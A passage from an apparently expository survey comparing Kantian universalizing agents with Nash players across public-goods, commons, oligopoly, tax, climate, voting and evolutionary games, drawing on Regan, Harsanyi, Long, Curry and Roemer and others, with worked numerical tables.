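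Kantians who apply the multiplicative test to the actual contributions are less exposed to free-riders. For each of them, x² equals the total contributed, so the cost of contributing, x²/2, is half the total, and each keeps the other half. The table below compares them with Kantians who always give 10.

| Kantians among ten | Kantian who gives 10 earns | Nash partner earns | Multiplicative Kantian gives | and earns | Nash partner earns |
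|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −31 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 12.0 |
| 2 | −22 | 27.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| 3 | −13 | 36.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 54.5 | 5.9 | 17.1 | 33.8 |
| 6 | 14 | 63.5 | 6.6 | 21.8 | 43.1 |
| 9 | 41 | 90.5 | 9.1 | 41.5 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 10.0 | 50.0 | – |

Multiplicative Kantians earn more than they would under all-Nash play once there are three of them, half as many as before. A lone one earns about 3 less than under all-Nash play, whereas a lone Kantian who gives 10 earns 40.5 less. But the earnings gap between the two types now widens as the number of Kantians grows, from about 6 to 41, because each Kantian gives more when there are more of them.

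In other games the gap can shrink as the share of Kantians grows. Long reports that he and Ghosh found this in 2015 in a different model of voluntary contributions, though Nash players still earned more than Kantians. If everyone benefits equally from a project, the gap can shrink only if the two types' costs of contributing move closer together. This could happen if the project's returns diminish so fast that each Kantian can give less when many share the work.

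### Admitting a Nash player who contributes

Lamprecht (2025), in *Group Size, Kant-Nash Interaction, and Public Goods*, shows that Kantians can be worse off when a Nash player joins the contribution game, even though the newcomer brings 1 unit that the others would not otherwise have had. He studies a community of inclusive Kantians and Nash players who provide a public good privately. An inclusive Kantian imagines that everyone will match its contribution, so in a larger group it thinks it gives up less for each unit of the public good. It therefore contributes more, but the Nash players don't match it, and what it actually gives up by contributing more can outweigh what the newcomer brings.

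In the contribution game, five Kantians on their own each give 5 and earn 12.5. If a Nash player joins, the group has six members, so each Kantian gives 6 and earns 13. After a second Nash player joins, each Kantian gives 7 and earns 12.5 again. After a third, each gives 8 and earns 11. If the Kantians had kept giving 5, the three Nash players' contributions would have raised each Kantian's payoff to 15.5.

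The first newcomer therefore helps the Kantians, and every later one hurts them, though all three contribute the same amount. Multiplicative Kantians would gain from every newcomer in this game, because they raise their contributions only in line with the actual total. So the harm comes from basing contributions on the number of members, regardless of how much those members contribute.

The Kantians face this choice only if they recognize that an applicant is a Nash player before they admit it. Once it has joined, an inclusive Kantian counts it like anyone else. This is strange, because the Kantians use what they know about the applicant when they vote on admission, then ignore it when they decide how much to give. An obvious remedy would be to keep using that knowledge and count only fellow Kantians.

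### When Nash players respond

The Nash players above always give 1 because a unit is worth the same to them however much the others give. More often, the first units of a public good are worth more than the later ones, so a Nash player gives less when others give more.

In an invented example, two agents each receive 3X − X²/2 from a total contribution of X, with the same costs as before. A Nash player then gives half the difference between 3 and its partner's contribution. Two Nash players give 1 each and earn 3.5, while two universalizers give 1.2 each and earn 3.6. When a universalizer pairs with a Nash player, the universalizer still gives 1.2, but the Nash player gives only 0.9, which cancels half of the universalizer's extra 0.2. The universalizer earns about 3.38, instead of the 3.46 it would have earned if its partner had kept giving 1. The Nash player earns 3.69.

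If each unit costs the giver the same however much it gives, a Nash player cuts its contribution by exactly as much as the Kantian raises its own. Until the Nash player gives nothing, the total stays the same and the Kantian only takes over its partner's costs.

Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* when a Nash player chooses less of the action as the other player chooses more. The fishers' hours are substitutes too. A fisher who goes home after 3 hours leaves more fish per hour for her neighbor, who responds by staying out longer. If he can choose any number of hours, his best reply is 4.5. He then catches 20.25 fish and she catches 13.5, compared with 16 each if both were Nash players.

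The multiplicative test leaves her much worse off. She would like everyone to cut back whenever the two of them fish for more than 6 hours in total. When her neighbor fishes for 4.5 hours, she cuts her own time to 1.5, so he increases his to 5.25, and she cuts hers to 0.75. Each round halves her hours. In the end she stays at home while he fishes for 6 hours and catches 36 fish.

In *Moral Geometry*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) find the same result, with identical arithmetic, for two firms that choose how much to sell in one market. The Kantian firm ends up selling nothing, and its rival becomes a monopolist. In the contribution game, a Kantian loses less by responding to what its partner actually does than by sticking to a fixed amount, but on the lake and in this market it loses more by responding, because the Nash player takes whatever the Kantian gives up.

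Larger groups have the same problem. If ten fishers share the lake, ten universalizers would fish for 0.6 hours each and catch 3.6 fish each, while ten Nash players would fish for about 1.09 hours each and catch only 1.19. In a mixed group where the universalizers always fish for 0.6 hours, two of them would be enough for each to catch more than 1.19 fish if the Nash players never changed their hours. But the Nash players respond by fishing longer, so it takes eight universalizers. The other two fishers then spend 2.4 hours each on the lake and catch four times as much as a universalizer. To respond this way, Nash players only have to notice, or correctly expect, how long the others fish, and don't need to know that they are universalizers.

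### When restraint invites restraint

A Nash player's response sometimes helps the Kantian. Actions are *strategic complements* when a Nash player does more in response to the other player doing more. Prices often work this way, because if one of two firms with similar products charges more, the other can raise its own price without losing many customers.

In Sloev and Lianos's example, two Nash firms charge about 6.67 and earn 44.4 each. If one firm applies the multiplicative test instead, it charges 8.57, and its Nash rival raises its price to 7.14. This Kantian firm earns 42.9. It would have earned only 40.8 if its rival had kept the old price, so the rival's increase recovers more than half of the loss. The Nash firm earns 51.0, slightly more than the 50 that each of two Kantian firms would earn. This is still absolute exploitation, but the Kantian firm earns less than 4% below what it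 would earn if both firms were Nash.

Long reports a model of price competition in which Kantian firms can earn more than Nash firms. He relates it to a known result that a merger between a few competing firms can be profitable. The merger result alone supports a weaker claim, because it compares the merging firms' earnings with what they earned before. It shows how a group of Kantians might escape absolute exploitation, but their rivals may still gain more than they do.

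Eichner and Pethig (2019), in *Kant-Nash tax competition*, study two countries that tax capital to pay for public services. Capital moves to wherever the tax is lower, so two Nash countries undercut each other and end up with too little revenue. A Kantian country sets a higher rate than a Nash country would in response to any given foreign rate. Its Nash partner then raises its own rate somewhat, which reduces the undercutting. If the countries are identical and capital is scarce enough, the Kantian country in a mixed pair still has the lowest welfare of any country in any pairing.

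But a Kantian country also lowers its tax rate when the other country does, so undercutting it brings a smaller advantage. In some economies, the Nash country would do better by becoming a second Kantian. Eichner and Pethig let each government choose its type out of self-interest before setting its tax rate. In those economies, neither government has a reason to switch type if both are Kantians or if both are Nash players. In the others, both choose to be Nash players, even though both would do better if they were Kantians. These results assume that each government knows the other's type when it sets its tax rate.

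A Kantian can also try to influence the response by choosing the scale on which it measures actions. Sloev and Lianos suppose that it announces the scale publicly and cannot change it later. In the market where firms choose quantities, the Kantian can use the right scale to get as close as it likes to the profit it would earn if every firm played Nash, but never above it. In the example with prices, it can earn 44.6, slightly more than if every firm played Nash. This requires the Nash firm to know about the announcement and believe it. One may also doubt whether a firm that chooses its moral measure for profit is still universalizing in any interesting sense.

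### A commons over time

When a resource regrows, restraint now can increase the stock later. Fish that a Kantian leaves in the lake this year can breed, but a Nash player can also catch them. *A Dynamic Game with Interaction between Kantian Players and Nashian Players* (Long, 2019) analyzes a well-known model of a common resource that infinitely lived players exploit period after period. Long defines a *feedback* Kant-Nash equilibrium, in which players follow rules that tie their use to the current stock of the resource. In his model, a sufficiently large fraction of Kantians can substantially reduce overuse, even if nobody punishes those who take too much.

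A hypothetical two-season example suggests how large that fraction may have to be. Ten fishers share a lake that holds 100 fish. Whatever they leave this season doubles, and they divide it equally next season. Each fisher values a 1% larger catch equally in either season. If a Nash fisher takes c fish and L remain at the end of the season, taking one more would raise his catch this season by a fraction 1/c and lower his catch next season by a fraction 1/L. He therefore stops when his catch equals the number of fish left in the lake.

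Ten Nash fishers take about 9 fish each and leave about 9. Ten universalizers take 5 each and leave 50. If five universalizers still take 5 each but fish alongside five Nash fishers, only 12.5 fish remain. With eight universalizers, 20 remain. Even with nine, the single Nash fisher takes 27.5 fish and leaves 27.5, which is about three times what ten Nash fishers leave but little more than half of what ten universalizers leave.

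Players in a feedback equilibrium need to see the stock. The Nash players also have to predict correctly how the Kantians will react to changes in it, because what they leave for later is worth less to them if others will take it. They can learn these reactions from the Kantians' behavior without knowing how the Kantians reason.

Rules meant to protect a commons can benefit one type more than the other. *The tragedy of the commons and socialization* (Bezin and Ponthière, 2019) models shepherds who graze sheep on shared land, some Kantians and some Nash players. A quota on sheep per shepherd leaves more grass for each animal. The Nash shepherds keep more sheep, so they gain more from the extra grass, and a weak quota can make them better off. A tax on sheep also improves the grazing, but shepherds with the largest flocks pay the most. In the paper's simulations, the tax favored the Kantians.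 The paper focuses on how these gains affect what parents teach their children, but the gains are uneven even if nobody's type changes.

### Climate mitigation

Greenhouse gas emissions are a commons problem between countries. Each country benefits from the output its own emissions make possible, but the damage it suffers depends on total emissions. Standard models of climate agreements assume that all countries are Nash players. Grafton and colleagues note that in a common version with identical countries, only two or three would join an agreement. They consider this too pessimistic, given the emissions policies of the European Union and several American states. They ask what would happen if some countries were Kantians.

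In Grafton and colleagues' model, each player has a set of *co-movers*, the players it supposes would scale their actions up or down along with it. Every player is its own co-mover. If nobody has any others, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and if everyone counts everyone, it is a Kantian equilibrium. They reserve the term "Kant-Nash equilibrium" for the case in between, where the Kantians are exclusive, counting one another and nobody else, and each Nash player counts only itself. The model also allows a player to suppose that others would follow only part of the way.

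They prove that their static emissions game has exactly one such equilibrium. The Kantian countries emit less than the Nash countries, and they behave as if they had merged into a single country that plays Nash against the rest. Under weak assumptions, the outcome is efficient among the Kantian countries, given the Nash countries' emissions. As the share of Kantian countries rises, the environment improves and both types of country become better off.

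They find the same pattern in a dynamic version, where pollution changes over time and countries can't fully commit to their future emissions. Long had earlier found something similar in a dynamic game of pollution abatement, where the environment was cleaner in the long run when more of the countries were Kantian.

Both types gain more in a world with more Kantians than in one with fewer, but this doesn't imply that a country would gain by becoming Kantian itself. The convert in the group of ten did not gain by converting.

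Grafton and colleagues assume that it is common knowledge which countries are Kantians. Their Kantians need this knowledge more than a fisher who always goes home after 3 hours, because each has to know whom to include when it imagines others moving with it. A Nash country could look like a Kantian if its emissions fell because of a recession or cheap natural gas, so countries may not be much easier to classify than strangers, even though they publish their emissions and climate policies.

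## Universalizing only over those who also universalize

Universalizers lose most to free-riders when they imagine the free-riders joining in. One remedy is for each universalizer to ask only what all *universalizers* should do and take everyone else's conduct as given, as Kantians do in Long's exclusive Kant-Nash equilibrium. Moral philosophers had arrived at a similar rule decades earlier while trying to repair utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the best consequences for everyone.

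### Regan's cooperators

*Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) starts from two ideas that utilitarians find equally compelling: that each person should produce the best consequences she can, given what others do, and that a group should produce the best consequences it can as a group. To show how these ideas conflict, Regan gives an example in which two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and can't influence each other. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. These numbers measure how good the outcome is overall, so neither agent can gain at the other's expense.

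If both hold back, each has done the best it could given the other's choice, yet they get 6 instead of 10. An agent who always does what would be best if everyone did it avoids this problem, but it pushes even when its partner doesn't, and then the outcome is worth 0. Regan wanted a theory that is *adaptable*, meaning that the agents who satisfy it, however few they are, produce the best consequences they can as a group given how everyone else behaves. He proved that a theory can't be adaptable if it only specifies acts such as "push". The essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that an adaptable theory has to require agents to use a particular decision procedure.

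In Regan's procedure, an agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences. It then does its part in the best plan for that group, given how non-members behave. Regan found the idea in a neglected passage by the economist Roy Harrod, who had suggested testing a useful practice that many people ignore by asking whether it would do enough good if only conscientious people followed it.

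If Poof is selfish and doesn't push, Whiff leaves him out of the plan and doesn't push either, so the outcome is worth 6. Whiff is then, in Regan's phrase, "co-operating with the empty class", and does the best act available to him.

### Ten agents again

In the contribution game, exclusive Kantians apply the same restriction to their own payoffs. Suppose m of the ten agents are Kantians and the rest are Nash players who each give 1. If every Kantian gives x, each earns mx + (10 − m) − x²/2. This is highest at x = m, where it equals m²/2 + 10 − m.

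| Kantians among ten | Each gives | and earns | Nash partner earns | Group total | Group total if Kantians give 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 95 | 135.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 | 216.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 22 | 39.5 | 290 | 338 |
| 9 | 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 455 | 459.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – | 500 | 500 |

Each Kantian's payoff exceeds the all-Nash payoff of 9.5 by (m − 1)²/2, so the Kantians never suffer absolute exploitation. They could always give 1 each and earn at least 9.5, so they would choose something else only if it earned them more. A lone Kantian has nobody else to universalize over and acts like a Nash player. Admitting a free-rider no longer hurts the Kantians, because they don't raise their own contributions when it joins.

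How much the restriction helps depends on what the Kantians would do without it. Three Kantians who always gave 10 would earn −13 each, so the restriction would raise their earnings by 24.5 each. But six Kantians who apply the multiplicative test to everyone's actual contributions already earn 21.8, and would gain only 0.2 from the restriction.

Nash players still exploit Kantians in relative terms. With six Kantians, each Nash player earns 17.5 more than each Kantian, and a Kantian would gain by leaving the group. If it left, the other five would each cut their contribution to 5, and it would earn 29.5 as a free-rider instead of 22. Leaving is beneficial unless the group is very small. One of three Kantians would break even by leaving, and one of two would lose half a unit.

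Groups of two or three are therefore the only ones that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, whatever the total number of agents. Standard models of self-interested countries predict climate agreements of about the same size. A larger group of Kantians can last only if its members have some other reason to stay. Long thinks they do, because they care about more than utility.

### Whose payoff counts

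The remedy makes the group as a whole worse off. When six Kantians cut their contributions from 10 to 6, they gain 48 between them (8 each), but the four free-riders lose 96, so the group total falls from 338 to 290. A Kantian may think it fair that free-riders bear this loss, but a utilitarian would have to count it.

The economist John Harsanyi was such a utilitarian. In *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985), he argues that the correct moral rule is the one that would yield the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it. His agents therefore assume that every utilitarian will use the same strategy, but not that anyone else will. In this respect they reason as exclusive Kantians do, but they count everyone's welfare, including the free-riders'.

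If each of m such agents gives one more unit, the whole group gains 10m, because every unit benefits all ten members. The extra cost to the m contributors is mx. The gain and the cost are equal at x = 10, however few contributors there are. Harsanyi's agents would therefore earn the same as Kantians who always give 10, which is 14 each if there are six of them and −31 if there is only one.

| Whose conduct the agent imagines changing | Whose payoff it counts | It gives |
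|---|---|---|
| Only its own | Its own | 1 |
| All universalizers' | Its own | m |
| Everyone's | Its own | 10 |
| Any of these | Everyone's | 10 |

So the protection comes from both restricting the imagined conduct and counting only one's own payoff. Regan's cooperators would also give 10 each, since they too aim at the best consequences overall. Regan's rule spares Whiff an effort that does no good, but it would still require one that helps others more than it hurts him. Regan and Harsanyi would both count it as a success if a lone cooperator gave up 40.5 so that nine free-riders could gain a total of 81.

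The Kantians could compromise between these positions and undo most of the damage to total welfare at little loss to themselves. Suppose they give each outsider's payoff a weight w between 0 and 1, and each of their own a weight of 1. They then contribute m + w(10 − m) each. With w = ½, six Kantians give 8 each and earn 20, and the group total is 326. Compared with giving 6, this lowers each Kantian's payoff by only 2 and raises the group total by 36. Going from 8 to 10 would lower each Kantian's payoff by another 6 and raise the group total by only 12.

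### Universalizing within one camp

Economists have long struggled to explain why people vote in large elections, since a single vote hardly ever decides one. In *A Theory of Participation in Elections*, Feddersen and Sandroni (2006) suppose that some supporters of each candidate are motivated to do their part for their side. Their part is to follow the best rule for which of their side's supporters should vote, given what the other side does.

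In an earlier version of the paper, Feddersen and Sandroni (2002) explain why they did not have these voters universalize more widely. Suppose a candidate can win only if all her supporters vote, but some of them will stay at home whatever happens. If the other supporters followed a rule chosen as if everyone would comply, they would vote and their candidate would still lose. Feddersen and Sandroni's ethical voters take the abstainers into account, so they stay at home too.

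If voters chose a rule for the entire electorate, including their opponents, each candidate's supporters would want one of their own to vote and everyone else to abstain. Their candidate would then win, and only one person would have to take the trouble to vote. But each camp would be assuming that the other will follow its rule, which it knows to be false. Feddersen and Sandroni therefore object that universalizing over everyone is inconsistent, whether or not anybody exploits the voters who do it.

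Their model reproduces some familiar features of elections. In its main example, if a fifth of the population supports one candidate and voting is burdensome enough, the dutiful members of this minority vote at twice the rate of the dutiful members of the majority. The majority can still expect twice as many votes and wins with a probability of three quarters.

In a contest, however, universalizing only within one's own camp can be wasteful. *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?* (Alger, Dierks and Laslier, 2025) compares voters who universalize over their fellow partisans with voters who universalize over supporters of both parties. Voters of the second kind consider how everyone should vote as if they themselves did not yet know which party they would support. When the parties share power according to their votes, partisan universalizing leads people on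 both sides to go to the trouble of voting in every equilibrium. When voters universalize over both parties, only one party's supporters turn out, apart from loyalists who always vote. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, partisan universalizers spend part of their effort canceling each other's votes.

In *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (Kordonis, 2016), each participant imagines that she belongs to a group and acts as if everyone in it were bound to follow the same strategy. These groups need not be mutual, so one person may include another who doesn't include her. Nash play and Harsanyi's solution are both limiting cases of the model.

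Kantians may misjudge how many players are Kantians, which lowers their earnings in the contribution game. If m Kantians each believe their group has g members, each gives g and earns (g − m)²/2 less than if they all had the right number. Six Kantians who mistake one Nash player for a Kantian lose only 0.5 each, but they lose 8 each if they mistake all four Nash players for Kantians. Overlooking one Kantian lowers earnings as much as including one free-rider. If the six split into two groups of three, and each group leaves the other out of its count, each Kantian gives 3 and earns 17.5 instead of 22.

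### When outsiders respond

Exclusive Kantians can count on earning at least 9.5 only because the Nash players always give 1. They do much worse when outsiders expand as the Kantians cut back.

Suppose ten firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to sell. The price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total sales, and production costs nothing. Economists call this Cournot competition with linear demand. (The lake with ten fishers has the same arithmetic, with hours in place of sales and fish per hour in place of the price.) If all ten are Nash firms, each sells about 1.09 units and earns 144/121, or about 1.19.

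If m of the firms become exclusive Kantians, they behave like a single seller, so the market has 11 − m independent sellers instead of ten. Each seller sells 12/(12 − m) units and earns 144/(12 − m)². The Kantian firms split one seller's earnings m ways, so each does better than under all-Nash play only if m(12 − m)² is below 121. This number is 128 with eight members and 81 with nine, so at least nine of the ten firms must join for the Kantian firms to gain.

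| Kantian firms among ten | Each earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 9 |
| 9 | 1.78 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.60 | – |

When eight firms hold back, they sell 3 units between them, or 0.375 each, and each of the two outsiders also sells 3. The remedy leaves the eight firms somewhat worse off here. They would have earned more, 1.44 each, if they had ignored the outsiders and sold 0.6 units each, the amount that would be best if all ten complied. As the outsiders sell more, the Kantian firms find it best to cut back further, and the outsiders expand again in response.

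Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, had found the same problem with mergers. They showed that if a merged firm competes as one seller against the remaining firms, as the standard theory assumes, some mergers reduce the merging firms' joint profits. Cave (1980), in *Losses Due to Merger*, reports an early version of this result as evidence against the intuition that unity makes strength.

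Exclusive Kantian firms resemble a merged firm without a signed agreement, much like the Kantian countries in *A brave new world?*. Long first defined the exclusive equilibrium for firms that choose quantities, as in the example above, so this kind of universalizing could lead to the same losses as mergers.

The requirement of nine firms out of ten depends on linear demand. *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* identifies a demand function under which any group of firms gains by merging. A small group can also gain more easily if firms compete on price, because when its members raise their prices, the other firms raise theirs too.

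The Kantians could also take the outsiders' response into account. Regan's rule allows this, since he counts non-members' dispositions to react to the cooperators' influence as part of their behavior. Suppose that the Kantian firms can commit to their joint sales, K, before the outsiders choose. Each outsider then sells (12 − K)/(11 − m) units, and the price is the same number. The Kantians' joint earnings are K(12 − K)/(11 − m), which are highest at K = 6, whatever the size of the group. Each member then earns 36/(m(11 − m)). This is always above the all-Nash level of 1.19, but only barely in a group of five or six, whose members earn 1.2 each.

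However, the firms now protect themselves by selling more instead of holding back. Two of them would sell 3 units each, almost three times as much as a Nash firm, and earn 2 each. Each outsider would earn 0.44, compared with 1.19 if all ten firms were Nash players. On the lake, two Kantian fishers who reasoned this way would cause more overfishing than if they had been Nash players. Six would fish for one hour each, only slightly less than Nash players do, and catch only slightly more.

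### How cooperators identify each other

Exclusive universalizers also have to know who belongs to their group. In Regan's theory, Whiff should treat Poof as a cooperator only if Poof is willing to cooperate, understands the situation, and correctly treats Whiff as a cooperator. The same conditions apply to how Poof should treat Whiff, so each has to judge whether the other regards him as a cooperator. Harrod's earlier version had a similar feature, and the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory.

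Regan shows the difficulty by trying several simple procedures. In the first, each agent identifies the others who are willing to cooperate, works out the best plan for the group, and carries out its part. Suppose Poof is willing but misunderstands the plan and doesn't push. Whiff follows the procedure perfectly, but he pushes alone and the outcome is worth 0.

Regan adds a step in which agents check each other for mistakes and exclude anyone who has made one. This catches Poof's misunderstanding, but Poof may make a mistake in the check itself. If he wrongly concludes that Whiff has made a mistake, he excludes Whiff and doesn't push. Whiff, who has found no mistake up to that point, pushes alone again. A second check would catch errors in the first but not its own, and every further check would have the same problem.

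A single check that also covered itself would be circular. Whether Whiff should exclude Poof at that step would depend on whether Poof makes an error there, which would depend on whether Whiff makes one.

Regan's eventual solution, which he calls procedure P, works by elimination. Each agent begins by treating everybody as a possible cooperator, then excludes those who will break off the procedure or ignore their own conclusions. It then goes through rounds of the following steps:

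1. Work out how the excluded agents will behave, and find the best plan for the rest.
2. Exclude anyone who has made a mistake in an earlier step. If there was such a person, start a new round.
3. If there was nobody to exclude, find out whether any remaining cooperator is starting another round. If so, exclude those who are stopping, and start another round as well.
4. If everyone is stopping, carry out one's part in the plan.

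The third step deals with the errors that defeated the simpler procedures. If Poof wrongly thinks he has found a mistake, he starts another round, so Whiff does too and can exclude Poof for the error. Regan proves that the procedure ends after a finite number of steps, that it isn't circular, and that the agents who carry it out without error identify one another, and no one else, as cooperators.

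For Regan, people can cooperate if they know that the others are well motivated and understand the situation, so long as nobody holds a *false* belief about what someone else believes. They don't also need infinitely many beliefs about each other's beliefs. Whiff only has to know that Poof will act on whatever Poof concludes, and doesn't have to predict whether Poof will push.

Regan offers procedure P as proof that such a theory is logically possible, and concedes that it would be very difficult to apply in most cases. When the procedure requires an agent to "ascertain" something about the others, Regan means only that the agent must have a correct belief, however the agent formed it. If Whiff sincerely tries to follow the procedure but misjudges Poof, he has not satisfied it, and he may still push alone.

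## Survival when types are visible, hidden or faked

Regan leaves open how cooperators recognize one another. Whether universalizers can do this also affects whether they survive. If people copy whoever earns more, or if those who earn more leave more descendants, a type that keeps earning less than others will become rarer.

Curry and Roemer model a large population of Kantians and Nash players who meet in random pairs to play a game. The type with the higher average payoff grows faster, whether people inherit their type or adopt it after seeing how others fare. A type is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, the few members of the other type earn less.

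The main game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns b, which is more than 1, and the cooperator earns a, which is less than 0.

### When agents can see each other's type

If types are visible, Kantians cooperate with each other and defect against Nash players. Curry and Roemer see no point in universalizing with a partner who is known not to do so. A Nash player then earns 0 in every match, while a Kantian earns 0 against Nash players and at least 1 against other Kantians. Kantians earn more on average whatever their share of the population, so they drive the Nash players to extinction.

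Kantians have only a small advantage while they are rare, because it comes entirely from meeting one another. If Kantians are 1% of the population and each earns 1 when matched with another Kantian and 0 otherwise, a Kantian averages 0.01 per match.

These Kantians switch between two ways of reasoning depending on the partner. Sloev and Lianos show that a Kantian can avoid exploitation without switching if it applies the multiplicative test only to contributions above the Nash level. In the two-agent contribution game, where a Nash player gives 1, two such Kantians each give 1 unit extra and earn 2. They would also pass the test by giving nothing extra, but Sloev and Lianos assume that they settle on the better outcome. A Nash partner gives nothing extra, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero, so the Kantian just chooses what is best for itself. It gives 1 too, and both earn 1.5.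 Kantians never earn less than Nash players in any match, and the Kantian type is evolutionarily stable.

The rule still depends on visibility, since the Kantian has to give 2 to one partner and 1 to another. It also works less well against a deliberate free-rider than against an ordinary Nash player. If the partner gives z more than the Nash level, the Kantian's test leads it to give √z more than that level. A partner who knows this and can commit first does best by giving about 1.63. The Kantian then gives 1.79 and earns 1.81, while the partner earns 2.10, slightly more than a Kantian earns when paired with another Kantian. The Kantian's payoff is always 1.5 + z/2, so it never suffers absolute exploitation, but free-riders of this kind could still spread among Kantians.

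### When types are hidden

Now suppose players know only the share of Nash players in the population. Curry and Roemer's Kantians choose the probability of cooperating that they would want all Kantians to use, given that Nash players always defect. They are therefore exclusive universalizers who expect no cooperation from Nash players but can't avoid meeting them.

Suppose a = −1, b = 1.5 and 10% of players are Nash players. If all Kantians cooperate, each earns 1 in the 90% of matches against other Kantians and −1 in the 10% against Nash players, for an average of 0.8. They would earn 0 if they all defected, so they cooperate. A Nash player earns 1.5 against Kantians and 0 against other Nash players, for an average of 1.35.

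| Share of Nash players | Kantians | A Kantian earns | A Nash player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | cooperate | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| 30% | cooperate | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| 49% | cooperate | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 60% | defect | 0 | 0 |

Nash players do better whenever Kantians cooperate at all, whatever numbers are chosen, because both types face the same mix of partners and defecting yields more against every partner. The share of Nash players therefore grows. Once it exceeds half, a Kantian would expect to lose by cooperating even if every other Kantian cooperated too, so the Kantians stop cooperating.

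Curry and Roemer say that the Kantians go extinct, but their proof shows only that either the Nash players drive them out or the Kantians defect and can't be told apart from Nash players. In the example, selection stops working against the Kantians once they fall to about half the population. They may survive, but they no longer cooperate, and the Nash players who profited from their cooperation also end up with 0. Inclusive Kantians, who would cooperate regardless of the mix, would keep losing until none were left.

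The share of Nash players at which Kantians stop cooperating depends on the payoffs. With a = −0.5 and b = 3, two players earn the most in total when only one of them defects, so Kantians randomize. They cooperate with probability 5/6 when there are no Nash players and 2/3 when half the population are Nash players. They stop cooperating only when Nash players reach five sixths of the population, and until then they earn less than Nash players.

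Curry and Roemer find the same reversal in the *random dictator game*. A coin flip decides which of two players divides one unit of a good, and each player values each extra amount less the more it already has. A Nash player keeps everything. Two Kantians each plan to keep half, because neither would want both to keep a larger or smaller share.

If types are visible, each Kantian paired with another Kantian gets half a unit for certain. Everyone else has an even chance of one unit or nothing, which is worth less to them. If an amount is worth its square root, for example, the Kantians' payoff is 0.71 and the others' is 0.5 on average. If types are hidden, Kantians keep more as the share of Nash players rises. With 10% Nash players, Kantians keep 55% and their average payoff is 0.67, compared with 0.80 for Nash players. With 50% Nash players, Kantians keep 80%. But they never stop giving altogether,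 so the two types never come to act alike, which would stop selection.

These results assume random matching. If Kantians meet one another more often than they would by chance, some degree of universalizing can survive even when types are hidden.

### Secret handshakes

Agents whose types are hidden could try to reveal them with a signal, which the economist Arthur Robson studied in 1990 and called a *secret handshake*. Suppose everyone defects, and a few newcomers appear who make a certain gesture. They cooperate with anyone who makes it back and defect against everyone else. They do as well as the others in most matches and better when they meet each other, so they spread.

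In the prisoner's dilemma, the handshakers' success attracts mimics, who make the gesture and then defect. With a = −1 and b = 1.5, a mimic earns 1.5 from each handshaker it meets, while handshakers earn only 1 from each other and lose 1 to each mimic. The mimics spread until everyone makes the gesture and defects. A new gesture could start the process again, but Curry and Roemer regard the handshake as only a short-run solution.

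In some other games, agents gain nothing by faking the signal. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch hares alone. Suppose each earns 1 if both hunt the stag and 0 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns −1 and the hare hunter 0.5. A mimic who promises to hunt the stag but hunts hares therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1. The handshake can help a population move from hares to stags because each choice is stable once everyone makes it, whereas defection is the only stable outcome in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden types.

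Curry and Roemer suggest that signals may be more useful in societies that can punish. Punishing every defector would be unfair to Kantians, who also defect when they believe they are facing a Nash player. But someone who has exchanged Kantian signals with the other player can't use this excuse. Signals therefore let a society punish only those who defect in bad faith, provided that others can observe both the signals and the actions.

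Recognizing others may also put an agent at a disadvantage. In DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton's *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, agents incur a penalty for the complexity of their strategies. A secret handshaker, which imitates the prevailing behavior toward strangers and cooperates with its own kind, needs a more complex strategy than an agent that always does the same thing. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this penalty prevents secret handshakers from invading.

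Curry and Roemer's result for visible types changes if telling the types apart even slightly lowers a Kantian's payoff. If it lowers the payoff by 0.05 per match, and two Kantians who meet earn 1 each, Kantians do better than Nash players only when they make up more than 5% of the population, so a few isolated Kantians would die out.

Checking partners also lowers a Kantian's payoff when there are no Nash players left. An agent that cooperates with everyone then earns 1, while a Kantian who still checks earns 0.95. The unconditional cooperators spread, and the next Nash player to arrive can easily exploit them. Even if checking didn't lower payoffs, nothing would select against agents who had lost the ability to check. Curry and Roemer's stability result doesn't cover this possibility, because their population contains only Kantians and Nash players.

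### Imperfect recognition

People's types are seldom fully visible or fully hidden. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier described people as "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. He distinguished *straightforward maximizers*, who are Nash players, from *constrained maximizers*, who cooperate with partners they expect to cooperate and defect against the rest. Constrained maximizers don't have to reason by universalizing, but they behave as Curry and Roemer's Kantians do when types are visible. Gauthier argued that a self-interested person would choose to become a constrained maximizer if enough others were and if people could recognize each other's types well enough.

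His condition follows from comparing the average payoffs. Suppose a lone defector earns 1, mutual cooperators 2/3 each, mutual defectors 1/3 each and a lone cooperator 0. Let

- r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population,
- p the probability that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and
- q the probability that one of them mistakes a Nash player for a cooperator and the Nash player takes advantage of this.

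In all other cases, both players defect and earn 1/3. A constrained maximizer gains 1/3 over this baseline when mutual recognition succeeds, which happens in a share rp of its matches. It loses 1/3 when a Nash player fools it, which happens in a share (1 − r)q. A Nash player gains 2/3 when it fools somebody, in a share rq of its matches. Constrained maximizers therefore do better if

rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3 > 2rq/3.

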